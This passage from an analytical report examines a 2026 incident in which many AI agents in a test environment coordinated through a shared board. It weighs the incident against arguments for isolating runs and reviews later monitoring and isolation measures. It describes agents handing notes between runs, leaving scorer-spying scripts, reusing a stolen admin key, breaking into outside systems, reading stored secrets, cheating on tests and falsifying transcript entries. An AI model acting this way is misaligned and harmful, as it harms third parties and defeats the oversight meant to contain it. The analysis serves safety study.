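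### Notes, scripts and keys that outlasted their runs

The founder of the main board had a limited budget. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer arrived with the same task and far more budget left. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer became the board's main organiser. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it.

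This carry-over happened without planted goals like those Das and colleagues used in their memory experiment. A defender of the no-carry-over premise can fairly reply that the newcomer already had the same task, so it would probably have pursued the same goal anyway. The handover passed on knowledge more than a goal, and the newcomer could start from where the founder had got to.

An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't watch its own scoring. Several other agents therefore left behind scripts that would report to the board once scoring began. Most of these failed or gave false alarms, but one, which half a dozen others had helped to build, sent back part of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to improve their own scripts.

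The most harmful leftovers were keys. On July 13, agents obtained a key that let them make themselves administrators of OpenAI's package store. On July 19, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found that key among the remains of the earlier activity and used it to regain control. Agents also got into the research cluster that day and read 956 stored secrets. A count of the harm on July 13 would have missed what the key made possible six days later, so both the no-growth premise and the no-carry-over premise failed.

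### The same dead end, over and over

The agents didn't need contact with each other to develop the same goal. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the other 700. Agents with these unsolved tasks had all run into the same obstacle, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

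The agents also kept inventing the same things independently. Two new boards appeared on July 8, about five hours apart, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. The first appeared about two and a half days after OpenAI had replaced the old store, and roughly a day after the tests resumed. Two agents also separately thought of personal mailboxes.

Wiping the store had erased the messages but left the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the old board, and some of that training had rewarded the agents for working around their restrictions. In one of the training runs behind the model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. This is strong evidence against independence between instances of this model, but weaker evidence about models with a different training history,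 whose instances may be less inclined to look for each other.

Once the agents had met, they influenced each other directly. Wijk and colleagues found that among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed that it could read Hugging Face's files. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

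Strictly speaking, the bounded-damage argument never applied to these agents, because their misalignment didn't stay within single runs. But OpenAI had designed the runs to be separate, so anyone relying on the argument on July 7 would have discovered the problem only after the agents had started communicating with each other.

### Agents that risked their own task

Mallen's case that selfish instances are safer assumes that each agent cares about its own reward and would have little reason to help another. Each agent in the incident had its own task and score. Even so, most freely shared what they found, often with no benefit to themselves, and the investigators didn't notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work.

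Some agents went further and volunteered for experiments that could end their own run. One agreed to run a test that might crash its environment, said it would report back, and sent no further messages. The others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned each other not to repeat the test. Another agent was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, and when the recruits hesitated, pressed them to keep their promises.

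The volunteers' behavior can also be read as more selfish. Many had already seen their flag by cheating and believed that the scorer would fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. One reasoned that its own prospects were close to zero, which made the sacrifice rational. The agent that first thought of the reporting scripts removed its own just before submitting because it didn't want to endanger its task. A general way to fool the scorer would also have helped nearly everyone on the board. OpenAI suspects that the habit of collaborating spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

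So agents with separate scores don't necessarily act as rivals, but the incident doesn't show what purely selfish agents would do. It also doesn't test Mallen's idea of agents informing on each other for a reward, because nobody had offered one. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

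### Evidence on the argument's side

The best evidence for the defence is that no new group rebuilt the attack on the same scale after the runs ended. The investigators' AI analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators, and all of them had stopped by early July 12. Activity on the board then fell sharply, and of about 37,600 messages that shared information or ideas, only around 200 date from the six days after July 13. Nobody has established why so many runs ended together. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, since the agents hadn't been expecting their budgets to run out then.

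This was close to an accidental experiment in switching agents off, and switching them off mostly worked. The knowledge on the board remained available, but it didn't make up for the loss of the agents that had been using it. The experiment wasn't clean, though, because some agents were already giving the attack less attention, and it had turned up little about the scorer. Message counts are also a poor measure of harm. The remaining agents were a smaller group with good access, and they did some of the worst damage later on July 12 and on July 13, when they collected more of Hugging Face's keys, joined the company's private network and downloaded its source code.

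The agents also failed at what they were trying to do. By July 13 they hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and OpenAI says their effort didn't improve their scores at all. More than a thousand agents had worked for five days, and by their own standard they would have done better to submit the flag on the first night. They had prepared altered versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test ever loaded one. They often worked together poorly, overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead with it.

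An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Agents often tried to get past automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people. Some agents refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner through a system the agents had broken into, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan.

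This fits Thorstad's point that a misaligned agent needn't want anything extreme, but a test score was enough of a motive for breaking into another company. Mallen had suggested that developers can easily give such agents what they want. That is reassuring only if the agents can tell when their goal has been satisfied. OpenAI's scorer would have given these agents the score they wanted, but they didn't know that, so they kept going.

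Many of these agents worked for days with budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the more reasoning they did. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the main board. Because so many of the runs were long, the incident provides little evidence about runs that last a few minutes, though it gives some support to the view that shorter runs are safer. That support is limited, because agents near the end of their budgets could still contribute by handing over notes or volunteering for a dangerous test, so many short runs that share a board can do part of the work of a long one.

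OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses for customers. In a later experiment, it found that its production instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied evenly, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700. The effect on a group might be larger, because each agent would have fewer others to join, but it took only one agent to start the board.

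### How much the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the board. They could read only a small part themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

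OpenAI redacted some figures and limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, with the rest paraphrased. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from the last week. OpenAI's account is the only source for the boards that appeared during training and for the break-in on July 19. The investigation's scope didn't include how training produced the behaviour, and the investigators couldn't run the main research model to test it.

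Some agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed a more skilful forgery. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

The sequence of events and the rough counts are the most reliable findings. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators could link 99 to an agent in their transcripts. The claims about motives are less reliable because they depend on an AI's classification of what other AIs wrote, and the investigators had no time to check that classification in detail.

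### The British tests later that month

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident between July 25 and 28, which included the attempt, described earlier, to push malicious code into a real software project. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the agents' instructions in 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

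So about 8% of the runs went out of bounds, and those runs averaged nearly two such actions each. The actions were concentrated in one model, Mythos 5, which suggests that the risk depends heavily on which weights an agent runs on, though this evidence would be weaker if Mythos 5 also did most of the runs. In its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the institute calls the attempts unsuccessful. In August, AISI was still unsure at what point the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

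CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on July 28. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this incident and OpenAI's had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in either case. The lack of monitoring may matter more for the recovery premise than how the agents got out.

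### Faster halts and stronger isolation

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls and no internet access. Automated monitors read the reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

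It is also working on the causes the runs shared, by rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken and by building training exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

OpenAI is also developing tools that let staff find and halt tests anywhere in the company, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. In the meantime, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

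A 30-minute limit would have been short enough to interrupt an attack that took hours to spread, though not the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. But the 30 minutes begin only when an alert reaches the staff on duty. An OpenAI team first saw agents using a message board in late May, and the company didn't shut ExploitGym down for good until nearly eight weeks later.

Stopping the agents also does not remove what they have built. After OpenAI began halting the runs on July 19, its staff still had to remove 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disable 311 repositories they had used for messages.
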